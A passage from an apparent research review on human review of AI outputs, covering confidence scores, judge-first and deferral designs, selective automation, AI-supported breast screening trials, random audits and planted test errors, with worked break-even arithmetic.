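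Tejeda Lemus and colleagues suspect that the worst classifier's scores misled people because they were also the worst calibrated, but the experiment could not separate the effects of poor calibration and poor accuracy. It also could not isolate the effect of showing scores, because the participants who saw them also saw the classifier's second and third guesses. With only 20 to 24 people per group, a few unusual participants could have shifted the results.

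People can learn to correct for misleading scores if they get enough feedback. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, showed 200 people a one-second animation of coloured dots, followed by an AI's answer about which colour had the most dots and its confidence score. Participants then judged whether the AI was right. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so people could improve only by learning what the scores meant from the feedback after each of 50 trials.

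| How the scores behaved | Correct judgements, first 10 trials | Correct judgements, last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Centred on 50% | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (high scores meant that the AI was probably wrong) | 42% | 69% |

Li and Steyvers describe the learning with a formula for v, the chance of being right that a person assigns to the AI when it states a confidence of c:

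log(v ÷ (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c ÷ (1 − c))

When the scores were too high, people's baseline trust (b) fell from 0.62 to −1.9, and their sensitivity to the score (w) rose from about 0.5 to nearly 3. At these average values, people first took a stated confidence of 60 percent to mean about a 70 percent chance of being right, and by the end about a one in three chance.

Reversed scores were much harder to learn. Among participants who saw them, 44 percent still judged no more than 60 percent of the later trials correctly, compared with under 15 percent in the other groups. Most people start by assuming that higher confidence means higher accuracy, and many could not drop that assumption. Real systems can also produce reversed scores. In the test with a teenager's writing, some leading language models were more confident when they were wrong than when they were right.

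The task also made learning unusually easy. A perfect observer could have used the score alone to tell right answers from wrong ones 97 percent of the time. Participants also learned the correct answer immediately, while a reviewer of routed cases may never learn it. And if a system with two possible labels routes everything below 0.80, the reviewer sees only scores between 0.50 and 0.80, which makes it harder to tell the cases apart by score.

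Confidence scores that are too low are also a problem. *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) found that people using an underconfident AI rejected more of its good advice than people using a well-calibrated one, so it improved their accuracy less.

Even good scores may not improve decisions if people and the machine struggle with the same cases. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment in which scores led people to accept confident recommendations more often than doubtful ones, as designers would hope. Their decisions got no better, because they also did badly on the doubtful cases and had no better answer to replace the AI's. The same review describes a study in which hedged wording made people less willing to accept an AI's answers but no more accurate.

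Explaining the source of the uncertainty did not help much either. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who got this explanation reported relying on the AI about as much as people who got none (33.4 and 32.0 on a scale from 10 to 50), and were just as confident in their decisions. Phrasing may matter more when the advice is biased. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, a study of crisis calls, biased advice swayed people when it was phrased as a recommendation but not when it was phrased as a factual flag.

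### A judgement before the output

People who commit to an answer before seeing the machine's output cannot use that output as their starting point. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this idea along with two related designs. One showed the AI's suggestion only on request, and the other made people wait 30 seconds for it. The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals, chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and picked a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75 percent of the time. For comparison, some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately, with or without a note of the AI's confidence when it was unsure.

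When the AI named the wrong ingredient, people followed its suggestion 64 percent of the time if they saw it immediately and 48 percent of the time with the three delayed designs. The delays also raised the share who found the right ingredient from 8 to 27 percent, which is less than half of the way to the 49 percent among people who had no AI.

Overall accuracy in finding the ingredient was about the same with the delays (57 percent) as without them (56 percent). A quarter of the suggestions were wrong, so these averages imply that accuracy when the AI was right fell from about 72 to 67 percent. The delays reduced over-reliance, but they also led people to follow less good advice, which roughly cancelled the benefit.

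Buçinca and colleagues report results for the three designs together and found no significant differences between them, so the experiment does not show that judging first works better than waiting or asking. The note about the AI's confidence, a form of flagging, also made no significant difference. But each participant saw only three wrong suggestions per design, which weakens the evidence against flagging.

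Participants also found the delayed designs more complex, and people who generally enjoy mental effort trusted and liked them less than the immediate ones. Yet these people gained the most from the delays, following 57 percent of wrong suggestions instead of 77 percent. An organisation that chose its review screen by staff preference might well pick the one that leads to more over-reliance.

In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested judging first separately from other measures, with professionals as the reviewers. Nineteen veterinary radiologists at the pet healthcare company Mars checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 kinds of findings. One group saw the AI's results along with each X-ray, while the other had to enter a provisional diagnosis first. Those who judged first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely changed their minds after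 seeing its results.

Judging a case before seeing the AI's results took no extra time, which surprised the researchers. But radiologists who judged first found the AI less useful, and when they disagreed with it they were less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. This is worrying because a disagreement is a good reason to ask. The AI was more accurate than the radiologists, so those who saw its results immediately did slightly better overall, even though they followed more of its mistakes. There were only 19 people across the two groups, so differences in individual skill could explain some of these results.

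Designs of this kind do not always help. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a 373-participant study in which three of them failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on judgements of psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

A first judgement also seems to protect people mainly when they are sure of it. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), each extra point of confidence people had in their own judgement before seeing the AI's recommendation was associated with 42 percent lower odds of adopting a recommendation that conflicted with it. Reviewers are often unsure about the cases a router sends them, so judging first may protect them least where the AI is most likely to be wrong.

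Buçinca and colleagues suggest using the stricter designs only in the small share of cases where they would probably improve the decision, taking the AI's uncertainty into account. A system could do this with a confidence threshold, showing confident outputs immediately and requiring reviewers to make their own judgement before seeing uncertain ones. Staff would then have to use the unpopular design less often.

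### Advice on request or after a disagreement

In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) tested delayed advice in three experiments. Participants decided whether two photographs showed the same man, with help from an AI that was right on 92.5 percent of the pairs.

In the first experiment, 80 people saw the AI's answer either immediately or only if they pressed a key. When they had to press a key, they asked for the answer on 26.5 percent of pairs, and their overall accuracy was about the same as when they saw it immediately. By not asking, they avoided some of the AI's mistakes but also made mistakes that its answer would have prevented. They followed the answer more often when they had asked for it than when it appeared immediately. Kokje and colleagues conclude that people ask when they are unsure, which makes it hard for them to notice that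 the answer is wrong.

In the second experiment, 77 people always saw the AI's answer and could also ask to see its similarity rating for the two faces. They asked on only 12.6 percent of pairs, apparently when they already doubted the answer, and then followed the answer less often. This mostly lowered their accuracy, because the AI was usually right.

The third experiment had 86 participants. In one condition, they saw the AI's answer immediately. In another, they first judged each pair on their own and saw the AI's answer only if it contradicted theirs. They could then change their minds.

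| Share of all decisions | Answer shown immediately | Answer shown only after a disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Person rejected a right answer | 5.58% | 4.01% |
| Person saw a wrong answer and accepted it | 2.12% | 0.90% |
| Person made the same mistake as the AI and so saw no answer | does not apply | 1.92% |
| All mistakes | 7.70% | 6.83% |

The drop from 2.12 to 0.90 percent, which Kokje and colleagues read as a reduction in over-reliance, overstates the benefit of having people judge first. The 2.12 percent includes some decisions in which people who saw the AI's wrong answer immediately would have made the same mistake alone. When people judged first, such mistakes were counted in a separate row because the AI's answer never appeared. With the two rows added together, people who judged first shared the AI's mistakes more often, in 2.82 percent of decisions compared with 2.12 percent.

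People and the AI again found some of the same pairs difficult. On about a quarter of the pairs the AI got wrong, people independently made the same mistake, and because no AI answer appeared, nothing prompted them to look again. When the AI contradicted them, people kept 84 percent of their correct first decisions, but they also kept 41 percent of their incorrect ones after seeing the right answer.

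Total mistakes fell slightly, but the difference was not statistically significant. The AI made only three mistakes in each block of 40 pairs, so the figures for its wrong answers are less certain than the rest. The design also requires a person to judge every case before the system can detect a disagreement, which removes the labour saving that makes routing attractive.

### Showing an output only where it helps

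A confidence score is a poor guide to whether the reviewer should see an output, according to Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I stay or should I show?*. The score reflects how hard a case is, while the decision to show an output should depend on how it will affect the person. They measure this effect as the value of information:

value of information = people's error rate without the output − their error rate with it

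The system should show the output only when the value of showing it is positive. If it can show only a limited number of outputs, it should start with those that have the highest value. In the wildlife experiment, the value of showing a prediction alone was positive where the AI was right and negative where it was wrong. Whether the AI is right isn't known in advance, so the system has to estimate the value from the features of the case.

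Giacchetta and colleagues used recorded decisions about which emails were fraudulent to train a program that chooses when to show people AI advice. People were right about 79 percent of the time without advice and 76 percent when they always saw it. Showing advice only on the most uncertain emails never improved accuracy over showing none. Accuracy reached about 81 percent when the program could show advice on up to 30 percent of emails. For a set of distorted pictures, where advice helped on average, accuracy was 77 percent without it, 85 percent when people always saw it and 86 percent at best with the program.

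The researchers then ran two experiments, with 545 participants in total, comparing the program with people who chose for themselves when to see the advice. On pictures, accuracy was 80 percent when the program chose and 77 percent when people did. On emails, it was 82 and 83 percent, a difference well within chance. The program may have lost its advantage on emails because people followed 85 percent of the advice that arrived unrequested, compared with 96 percent of the advice they had asked for. Most of the advice was right, so following it more often helped. The same tendency would make requested advice more dangerous whenever it was wrong.

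Training such a program requires the right answer to each case, along with decisions from some people who saw the output and others who did not. An agency that has always shown reviewers every label would have to hide some labels for a while to collect decisions made without them.

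## What happens to the confident outputs that are not sent for review?

Routing can also change how people treat the outputs it does not send to reviewers. Under selective automation, nobody sees the 400 confident errors in the building example. Under withholding and flagging, people still see them, but they know the system has already picked out the doubtful cases, so they may check the rest less carefully than before. They would then over-rely less on the uncertain labels and more on the confident ones.

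### When the loss outweighs the gain

Whether routing removes more errors than it lets in depends on four quantities:

- c is the share of all wrong outputs that the system routes to reviewers.
- a0 is the share of wrong outputs that people accepted before routing.
- ar is the share of wrong outputs that people accept among the routed cases.
- au is the share that people accept among the unrouted cases. If nobody looks at those, au is 1.

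Before routing, a share a0 of the wrong outputs survives. Afterwards, the surviving share is c × ar + (1 − c) × au. Routing helps only if this is smaller than a0, which rearranges to:

c × (a0 − ar) > (1 − c) × (au − a0)

The left side is the share of errors removed by checking the routed cases more closely, and the right side is the share let through by checking the other cases less carefully.

Suppose reviewers used to look at all 10,000 labels and accepted half of the 1,000 wrong ones, so a0 = 0.5. The agency now sends reviewers only the 2,000 labels with the lowest confidence, which contain 600 of the errors, so c = 0.6. With more time for each building, reviewers accept only 30 percent of these 600 wrong labels, so ar = 0.3.

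| Arrangement | Surviving errors among the 600 uncertain ones | Surviving errors among the 400 confident ones | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full review, no routing | 300 | 200 | 500 |
| Routing, other labels checked as before (au = 0.5) | 180 | 200 | 380 |
| Routing, other labels checked less (au = 0.8) | 180 | 320 | 500 |
| Routing, other labels not checked (au = 1) | 180 | 400 | 580 |

Routing breaks even when people accept 80 percent of the confident errors (au = 0.8). If they accept more, the agency would have done better without routing, even though its reviewers have become much better at the cases they receive.

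When nobody checks the unrouted labels, the condition simplifies to c > (1 − a0) ÷ (1 − ar), which is 71 percent here. The example falls short because its scores put only 60 percent of the errors in the review queue. Routing 4,000 labels would put 80 percent there, which would leave 440 errors if reviewers stayed just as careful with twice the work.

These figures are illustrative, and they leave out the mistakes reviewers add by overturning correct labels. If reviewers overturn a share s of the correct labels they check, full review adds 9,000 × s mistakes because it covers all 9,000 correct labels, while routing with no other checks adds only 1,400 × s. Once s passes about 1 percent, routing with no other checks produces a map with fewer mistakes than full review. Leaving confident outputs unreviewed can therefore be the right policy even when it lets every confident error through.

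If confident errors are harder to spot, au can exceed a0 even when people check as carefully as before. Suppose that before routing began, people accepted 40 percent of the uncertain errors and 65 percent of the confident ones, which still averages 50 percent over all errors. If their behaviour doesn't change, ar is 0.4 and au is 0.65, and the two sides of the condition are equal.

### Do people relax when outputs become more reliable?

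People have good reason to check confident labels less, since fewer of them are wrong. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* models a person who can either follow a machine or make an effort that guarantees the right answer. If a right decision adds 1 to the person's utility and the effort subtracts C, the person makes the effort only when the machine's chance of being wrong is greater than C. This is much like Chow's rule, except that the person applies it privately and counts only their own effort.

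Suppose a reviewer with a C of 0.07 sees no scores and knows only the labels' average accuracy. Before routing, each label has a 10 percent chance of being wrong, so the reviewer checks them all. After routing, an unrouted label has a 5 percent chance of being wrong, so the reviewer stops checking the unrouted labels. The model is extreme because it assumes effort always succeeds, but it shows how a perfectly rational person could let au jump to 1.

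Dell'Acqua tested the idea with 181 professional recruiters. Each recruiter read 44 job applications and judged whether each candidate's mathematical ability was above a threshold. The applications came from an international survey of adult skills, so Dell'Acqua knew the candidates' real test scores. Some recruiters had no AI. Others had an AI whose recommendations were right about 75 percent of the time, about 85 percent, or always, and the instructions gave its approximate accuracy. The first 12 applications were practice with feedback, and the results come from the other 32. The figures below are adjusted averages that exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

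| AI's accuracy | Recommendations that recruiters followed | Correct decisions | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | does not apply | 72.3% | 20 |
| 75% | 53% | 75.4% | 30 |
| 85% | 74% | 74.4% | 19 |
| 100% | 85% | 84.8% | 19 |

Recruiters with the 75 percent AI spent 50 percent longer on each application than the others. Dell'Acqua concludes that a better AI can lead to worse decisions, but the evidence is weak. The one-point difference between the 75 and 85 percent groups could easily be chance. The difference was borderline significant on a ten-point scale that also counted recruiters' confidence.

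The time recruiters spent doesn't quite fit the paper's title either. Those with the 85 percent AI spent about as long on each application as those with no AI. The poorer AI seems to have made recruiters look harder, rather than the better AI making them less attentive.

Collins (2024) points out in *Human-AI collaboration* that recruiters with the better AI would have been right 85 percent of the time if they had always followed it. The averages imply that in every 100 decisions they followed about 7 wrong recommendations, roughly half of the AI's mistakes, and overruled about 18 right ones. Rejecting good advice therefore caused more errors than accepting bad advice.

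The 53 percent in the table is hard to believe. If recruiters followed only 53 percent of the recommendations from an AI that was right 75 percent of the time, they would have had to reject about 95 percent of its mistakes to get 75 percent of their decisions right. Collins also notes that the instructions described the two systems in different words as well as different numbers. One had performed "very well" and made "a few mistakes", while the other had performed "well" and made "some mistakes". Collins expects the differences in time and effort to hold up in a repeat of the experiment better than the difference in accuracy.

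### Unmarked items gain credibility

Some people take a missing warning as a sign of approval, as *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020) found with news headlines. In the first study, 5,271 American participants rated the accuracy of 12 true and 12 false headlines. For some participants, half of the false headlines carried the warning "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers", which Facebook had used. On a scale from 0 to 1, the warning lowered the average rating of a false headline from 0.220 to 0.187. Warnings on some headlines also raised the average rating of those without one, from 0.220 to 0.229 for false headlines and from 0.530 to 0.542 for true headlines. When the researchers asked some participants what a missing warning meant, 21.5 percent said that fact-checkers had verified the headline.

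The effects were larger in a second study, in which 1,568 people said whether they would consider sharing headlines on social media. Without any stamps, participants would consider sharing 29.8 percent of the false headlines. When three quarters of the false headlines carried a red "FALSE" stamp, participants would consider sharing 16.1 percent of the stamped headlines and 36.2 percent of the unstamped false headlines.

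Putting these figures into the break-even condition (c = 0.75, a0 = 29.8 percent, ar = 16.1 percent and au = 36.2 percent) gives 10.3 percentage points on the left side and 1.6 on the right, so the warnings did far more good than harm. Overall, willingness to share false headlines fell from 29.8 to 21.1 percent. If the same rates had applied with fewer stamps, warnings covering less than about a third of the false headlines would have increased overall willingness to share them. This threshold is only a rough guide, because readers would probably infer less from a missing stamp if stamps were rare.

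Trusting unmarked items more can be rational. Pennycook and colleagues show this with a model based on Bayes' rule, in which an unmarked headline is more likely to be true because fact-checkers may have cleared it. Similarly, an unflagged building label is more reliable than the average label. But people then also put more trust in the errors that the marking missed, which most need a sceptical reader.

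Pennycook and colleagues also found a way to remove the effect. When three quarters of the true headlines carried a "TRUE" stamp as well, participants could tell that nobody had checked the unstamped headlines, and they were slightly less willing to share them than people who saw no stamps. A damage map could similarly mark the labels a person has confirmed, so that nobody mistakes an unreviewed label for a reviewed one. However, a confirmation would deserve less trust than a fact-checker's verdict if the reviewer had merely agreed with the machine.

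### When checking makes confident outputs worse

In a fact-checking experiment, people did worse on cases where the AI was confident than the AI would have done alone. The experiment comes from *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025; revised August 2026), which aimed to find the best division of work without testing every possible design. Agarwal and Moehring also worked on the study of radiologists who gave too little weight to AI predictions.

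Their method relies on one function, V(x). Suppose that an AI assesses the probability that a statement is true as x, and that the assessment is calibrated. V(x) is the probability that a person who sees x classifies the statement correctly. If the AI decides alone, it picks the likelier answer and is right with a probability of x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. The rule for dividing the work is then:

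let the AI decide when V(x) < max(x, 1 − x), and otherwise give the case to a person

A person who combined all the evidence properly would never meet the first condition, because they could always do as well as the AI by copying it. Automation is worthwhile only where people do worse than they would by copying the AI.

The method assumes that a person's accuracy depends only on the value of x shown on the screen, not on how the system chose which cases to send. If that is true, researchers can predict how other designs would perform from one experiment in which people see every assessment.

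In July 2024, 1,501 American participants each judged 30 statements based on Wikipedia, with GPT-4o's assessment of the probability that each was true. They could search the web, earned a bonus for correct answers and learned the truth after each statement. When the assessment was 0.50, people were right 62 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for the AI alone. At 0.57, the estimates were 64 percent for people and 57 percent for the AI. People did worse than the AI alone when the assessment was below 0.33 or above 0.69. At 0.81, for example, people were right 79 percent of the time and the AI 81 percent, and at 0.24 people were right 73 percent of the time and the AI 76 percent.

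They also spent about 40 percent less time on a statement when the AI rated it as certain to be true than when the AI gave it a 50 percent chance. The researchers used these results to predict the accuracy of several designs. In September they tested the designs on new participants, who each judged 40 statements.

| Who decides | Predicted accuracy | Accuracy in the second stage |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 73.3% | no people needed |
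| People, without AI assessments | 67.3% | 68.9% |
| People, always with AI assessments | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest without AI assessments | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest with AI assessments | 75.1% | 74.9% |

The 73.5 percent is the result of the first stage. The other predictions for designs that involved people were within 1.6 points of the actual results, which is good for a method that used data from only one of the designs. Selective automation scored 2.6 points higher than having people judge every case with the AI's assessment, and 1.6 points higher than the AI alone. When the AI is close to 50 percent, its assessment gives people little information, and showing it to them on uncertain cases added only 0.2 points, which is well within chance.

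The gain from automation came from taking people off the confident cases. Their reduced effort on these cases played a small part. Seeing an AI assessment above 0.75 cut the time people spent by about 7 seconds and hardly changed the quality of the information they found. When the assessment was below 0.25, their own information became less accurate by a modest 2.7 points. Their overconfidence in their own judgment was a larger problem. Of the statements that participants called definitely false, 29 percent were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting people's underestimate of the AI would add only 0.1. The radiologists in the earlier study had the opposite problem, and the researchers suggest that professionals may know their own abilities better but be warier of outside advice.

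In terms of the break-even example, the participants in this experiment would have corrected some of the AI's confident errors but spoiled more of its correct outputs. This doesn't show that the confident errors were harmless. When the AI alone decides statements with an average assessment of 0.81, it gets 19 percent of them wrong, and no person can correct those errors.

The balance shifts further towards automation as models improve. Agarwal and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, on 5,000 of the statements and combined its assessments with V(x) from the 2024 participants. With web access, the model was right on 86.4 percent of the statements. Accuracy would fall to 83.0 percent if people saw all of its assessments and made the decisions themselves. The best division between people and the AI would still send people 13.9 percent of the statements, compared with 45.5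 percent for GPT-4o. It would beat the AI alone by only 0.4 percentage points, compared with 2.3 for GPT-4o.

These figures come from a calculation, and people who work with a much better AI might learn to follow it more. The answer key also limits the comparison. Of the 20 supposed model mistakes that the researchers examined, 12 involved a wrong or ambiguous answer in the database, so the model's true accuracy is probably well above 86 percent.

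### Less human reading in breast screening

Two large programmes have tried giving less human review to outputs that an AI rates as safe. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) randomly assigned about 106,000 women to either that procedure or one in which an AI scored each examination from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. Examinations scored 1 to 9 went to one radiologist and those scored 10 went to two, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The AI also marked suspicious spots for the radiologists.

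The score measures risk rather than confidence, but using it concentrates human effort in the same way, and every examination still had a human reader. About 90 percent of examinations had a single reading, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. Dropping one of two readings for that share should cut the work by 45 percent, and *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports an actual reduction of 44.2 percent. It also reports that radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with the AI and 5.0 without it.

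The researchers had to wait two years and count interval cancers to check whether radiologists missed fewer cancers among the women with low scores, because finding more cancers at screening doesn't show this. Doctors diagnose interval cancers between screening rounds, after an apparently normal result. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with the AI and 1.76 without it. Screening caught 80.5 percent of cancers with the AI and 73.8 percent without it, and cleared the same share of healthy women in both groups.

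Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* is subtitled "Fewer missed cancer cases", but the difference behind that claim, 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, could be due to chance. The plausible range runs from 35 percent fewer interval cancers to 18 percent more, just inside the limit of 20 percent more that the researchers had set in advance. So the trial is good evidence that the new procedure as a whole did no serious harm. It can't show that a single reading is as safe as two for women with low scores, because the marks on suspicious spots may have prevented enough misses to hide any extra ones caused by single reading.

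*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) followed 461,818 women in Germany. The confident cases were the least suspicious examinations, 57 percent of the total, which an AI tagged "normal". Two radiologists still read every examination, but each could choose whether to use a viewer that showed the tags.

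Radiologists who used the viewer spent an average of 39 seconds on examinations tagged "normal" and 67 seconds on other examinations. The tag may have encouraged them to hurry, or the tagged examinations may have been easier. The study can't separate these explanations because it could not time radiologists who worked without the viewer.

The number of cancers found is more informative. When at least one radiologist used the viewer, screening found 20 cancers among 154,891 examinations tagged "normal", or 1.3 per 10,000. When neither used it, and so neither saw the tag, it found 25 among 107,164, or 2.3 per 10,000. At that higher rate, radiologists would have found about 36 cancers in the first group instead of 20. A rise in au would look like this, but the evidence is thin. The numbers are small enough that chance could nearly explain the gap, and radiologists chose when to use the viewer,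 using it more often on examinations with the tag.

Even if the loss was real, other parts of the system probably made up for it. When a radiologist using the viewer judged an examination normal but the AI rated it highly suspicious, an alert prompted them to look again. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of these alerts, and 204 of the women turned out to have cancer. The other radiologist might have caught some of these cancers without the alerts. Overall, the cancer detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 with the AI and 5.7 without, after adjusting for differences between the groups.

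Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the examinations tagged "normal". The detection rate would still have been 16.7 percent higher than without the AI, compared with the 17.6 percent they observed, and 15 percent fewer women would have been called back for tests. Human reading of these examinations found 20 cancers and led to 1,905 recalls. A screening programme might reasonably decide either to keep or to stop reading them, but it has the figures to make that decision only because radiologists read the confident cases and recorded what they found.

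### Random audits

Most agencies have no record of how often the outputs they don't send for review are wrong. They could estimate this by having people check a random sample of those outputs, though the case for doing so rests more on arithmetic than on trials. If auditors check 200 of the 8,000 confident building labels, they should find about 10 errors. The agency could then estimate an error rate of 5 percent, with a plausible range of roughly 2 to 8 percent. That is precise enough to detect a jump to 15 percent after a flood damages houses in ways the software wasn't trained to recognize.

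An audit corrects very little by itself, since these 200 checks would reach only 10 of the 400 confident errors. If the agency takes the checks out of its budget of 2,000 reviews, it also misses about 30 errors that the replaced reviews would have reached. The audit's benefit is information about the threshold and the scores, which the agency can use to change them.

The auditors have to work without seeing the machine's labels. If they see the labels and accept half of the wrong ones, the measured error rate will be 2.5 percent when the true rate is 5 percent. They also need better evidence than the software's satellite image, such as a visit or a street photograph, which raises the cost per building.

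Random audits work badly when errors are rare. In the German study, screening confirmed only about one cancer for every 5,800 examinations tagged "normal", so a random check of 1,000 would most likely find none. An auditor who finds no errors in 1,000 cases can conclude only that the true rate is probably below 3 per 1,000, which is not reassuring when the errors are missed cancers. MASAI avoided this problem by following every woman for two years. A disaster agency could similarly compare its map with later building inspections, though the results would come too late to help in that disaster.

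The prospect of an audit might also make people check unrouted labels more carefully, but a small audit gives them little reason to. For the reviewer in Dell'Acqua's model, suppose the effort of checking a label equals 0.07 of the value of a correct decision, and unrouted labels are wrong 5 percent of the time. If auditors recheck one label in 40, this reviewer would start checking again only if each missed error they found carried an extra penalty worth at least 16 correct decisions.

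### Planted test errors

Where people still see the confident outputs, an agency can insert some labels it knows are wrong and count how many people accept. Airport security uses a version of this, in which software adds images of fictitious weapons to X-ray scans of real luggage. The agency can use an audit to find how many confident errors there are, and planted errors to find how many of them people let through, which is au. Together these give the figures for the right side of the break-even condition.

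The estimate needs a fair number of planted errors. If people accept 80 of 100, the true rate could plausibly be from 72 to 88 percent, so the agency can't tell whether it is above or below its break-even point of 80 percent. With 400 planted errors, the range narrows to about 76 to 84 percent. But 400 would also double the number of wrong labels among the confident labels, and people may behave differently when errors are more common.

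That could be an advantage, because with 400 planted errors, 9.5 percent of the unrouted labels would be wrong, and the reviewer in Dell'Acqua's model would go back to checking them all. Real people are less predictable. The recruiters with the less accurate AI spent longer on each application, but their decisions were little more accurate. Skitka's students followed most of the false instructions from an aid that failed on 12 of 100 events. Neither group got feedback on its mistakes while its performance was being measured, whereas a system with planted errors can tell people immediately when they miss one. This feedback is probably the most useful part of the method, since people in other experiments learned quickly from it.

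The agency's choice of planted errors affects the result. If it labels a flattened house "undamaged", almost anyone will notice, and au will look reassuringly low. Real confident errors tend to occur where the evidence is misleading, so the best errors to plant are real mistakes found in earlier audits. This is a good reason to run audits first. The agency must also remove every planted error before a rescue team uses the map.

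Planted errors can also make people too suspicious of correct labels. Of the 8,000 confident labels, 7,600 are correct. If planted errors lead people to wrongly overturn an additional 1 percent of the correct ones, the map gains 76 mistakes. To offset that, the share of the 400 real errors that people accept would have to fall by 19 percentage points. An agency that uses planted errors should also count how many correct labels people reject, and stop planting errors if that number rises faster than the number of real errors people catch.

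## How does receiving only the hard cases affect reviewers?

Routing uncertain cases to reviewers changes their work throughout a shift. The cases are harder on average, the same answer may come up many times in a row, and most of the software outputs they see are uncertain ones. If the software refers more cases than reviewers can handle, a backlog builds up. Researchers have studied these effects separately, mostly in experiments far shorter than a shift.

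### More referrals, more work

Salehi, Chiou and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Deferral in a Human-AI Joint Face-Matching Task*, varied how often an automated face-verification system left the decision to the people using it. Higher deferral rates went with higher sensitivity, which presumably means a better ability to tell matching faces from non-matching ones. They also went with a heavier workload, lower throughput and less trust in the AI.

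The higher sensitivity could have two causes. Reviewers may concentrate better when they make more of the decisions, or the cases may get easier, because a system that defers its least certain cases first has to include more certain ones as the deferral rate rises. In the building example, 38 percent of the routed labels are wrong if the agency routes 1,000, but only 20 percent if it routes 4,000. Since people and machines tend to struggle with the same cases, reviewers would show higher sensitivity on the longer list even if they concentrated no better.

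*Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, a 2026 article from the UK, raises concerns about the opposite arrangement, in which AI takes the easy cases away. Radiologists would be left with a higher share of complex or subtle X-rays, which could tire them and lead to errors. They might also lose their feel for what a normal X-ray looks like, and trainees would see too few to develop it. The article suggests more frequent breaks and giving radiologists some normal X-rays at random, which could also serve as a random audit. These concerns are sensible, but they are not measured effects. Some evidence also suggests that people like hard cases. Pesenti and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Hemmer and colleagues in which people who worked on deferred cases were more satisfied, and more confident in their abilities, than people who got a random selection.

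### When the problem is rare

People tend to miss a target more often when it is rare. Researchers have found this in laboratory searches, in simulated baggage screening with trained staff and in real breast screening, typically where the target appears in no more than a tenth of the images. Searchers stop looking sooner when an image seems empty, and they want stronger evidence before they report a target.

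Routing changes how rare a problem is in the reviewer's queue:

share of problems in the queue = share of problems in all cases × (share of the problems that the system routes ÷ deferral rate)

Pesenti and colleagues' chest X-ray systems, for example, deferred a far larger share of the rarer class than of the common one. If the rarer class made up 3.2 percent of all images, as it did in training, it would make up 12 to 16 percent of the reviewer's queue and only about 2 percent of the images the systems kept. Routing would then make the task easier for the reviewer in this respect and harder for anyone who checks the remaining images.

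The gain is much smaller when software only removes the safest cases. In breast screening, over 99 percent of examinations show no cancer, according to *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* (2026). Suppose that 80 of 10,000 women have cancer, and that software clears the 6,000 safest examinations, including 4 of the cancers. The share of examinations with cancer among those the radiologists read rises only from 0.8 to 1.9 percent. Routing can also make problems rarer among the cases reviewers see. If the software recognises most problems with confidence, and routes 20 percent of all cases but only 10 percent of the problems, the share of problems in the queue is half their share in all cases.

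Identity checks are a good place to study rare mismatches because almost everyone at a border carries their own passport. *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment by Papesh and Goldinger in which people missed a quarter of the mismatched faces when half of all pairs were mismatched, and nearly half of them when only 10 percent of pairs were. *You shall not pass*, a 2020 study of fake identity documents, found that people made more errors on whichever kind of pair was rarer, even when that kind made up 20 percent of the pairs. Two other studies found no significant difference in accuracy.

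Mueller and colleagues tested how well people match faces with help from a face-recognition system. They kept the number of mismatches fixed at 16 of 160 pairs and told participants that the share was about 10 percent. For each pair, 54 people saw the system's similarity score, and 56 saw only its verdict, "match" or "mismatch". Both groups improved by about the same amount with the system's help, but nobody in either group got every pair right, even though the system did.

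People who saw only the verdict were more inclined to answer "match", so they missed more mismatches. This tendency appeared within the first 40 pairs and affected even the judgements they made before seeing the verdict on a pair. The bare verdict may not have caused it, though, because another 111 people judged the same pairs without any software, and their tendency did not differ significantly from the verdict group's. It seems more likely that the rarity of mismatches produced the tendency and that the scores reduced it.

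*Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) varied the share of mismatched pairs. Its 78 participants judged three blocks of 40 pairs, in which 50, 10 or 5 percent were mismatched, with advice from an AI that was wrong on three pairs per block. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the blocks, although participants leaned towards "match" in the two where mismatches were rare.

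This was a weak test, because 5 percent of 40 pairs is only two mismatches. The study's statistical model implies that a typical participant caught about 87 percent of mismatches when half the pairs were mismatched, 64 percent when a tenth were, and 87 percent when a twentieth were. The difficulty of a handful of faces can probably explain this drop and full recovery, which would be hard to attribute to rarity.

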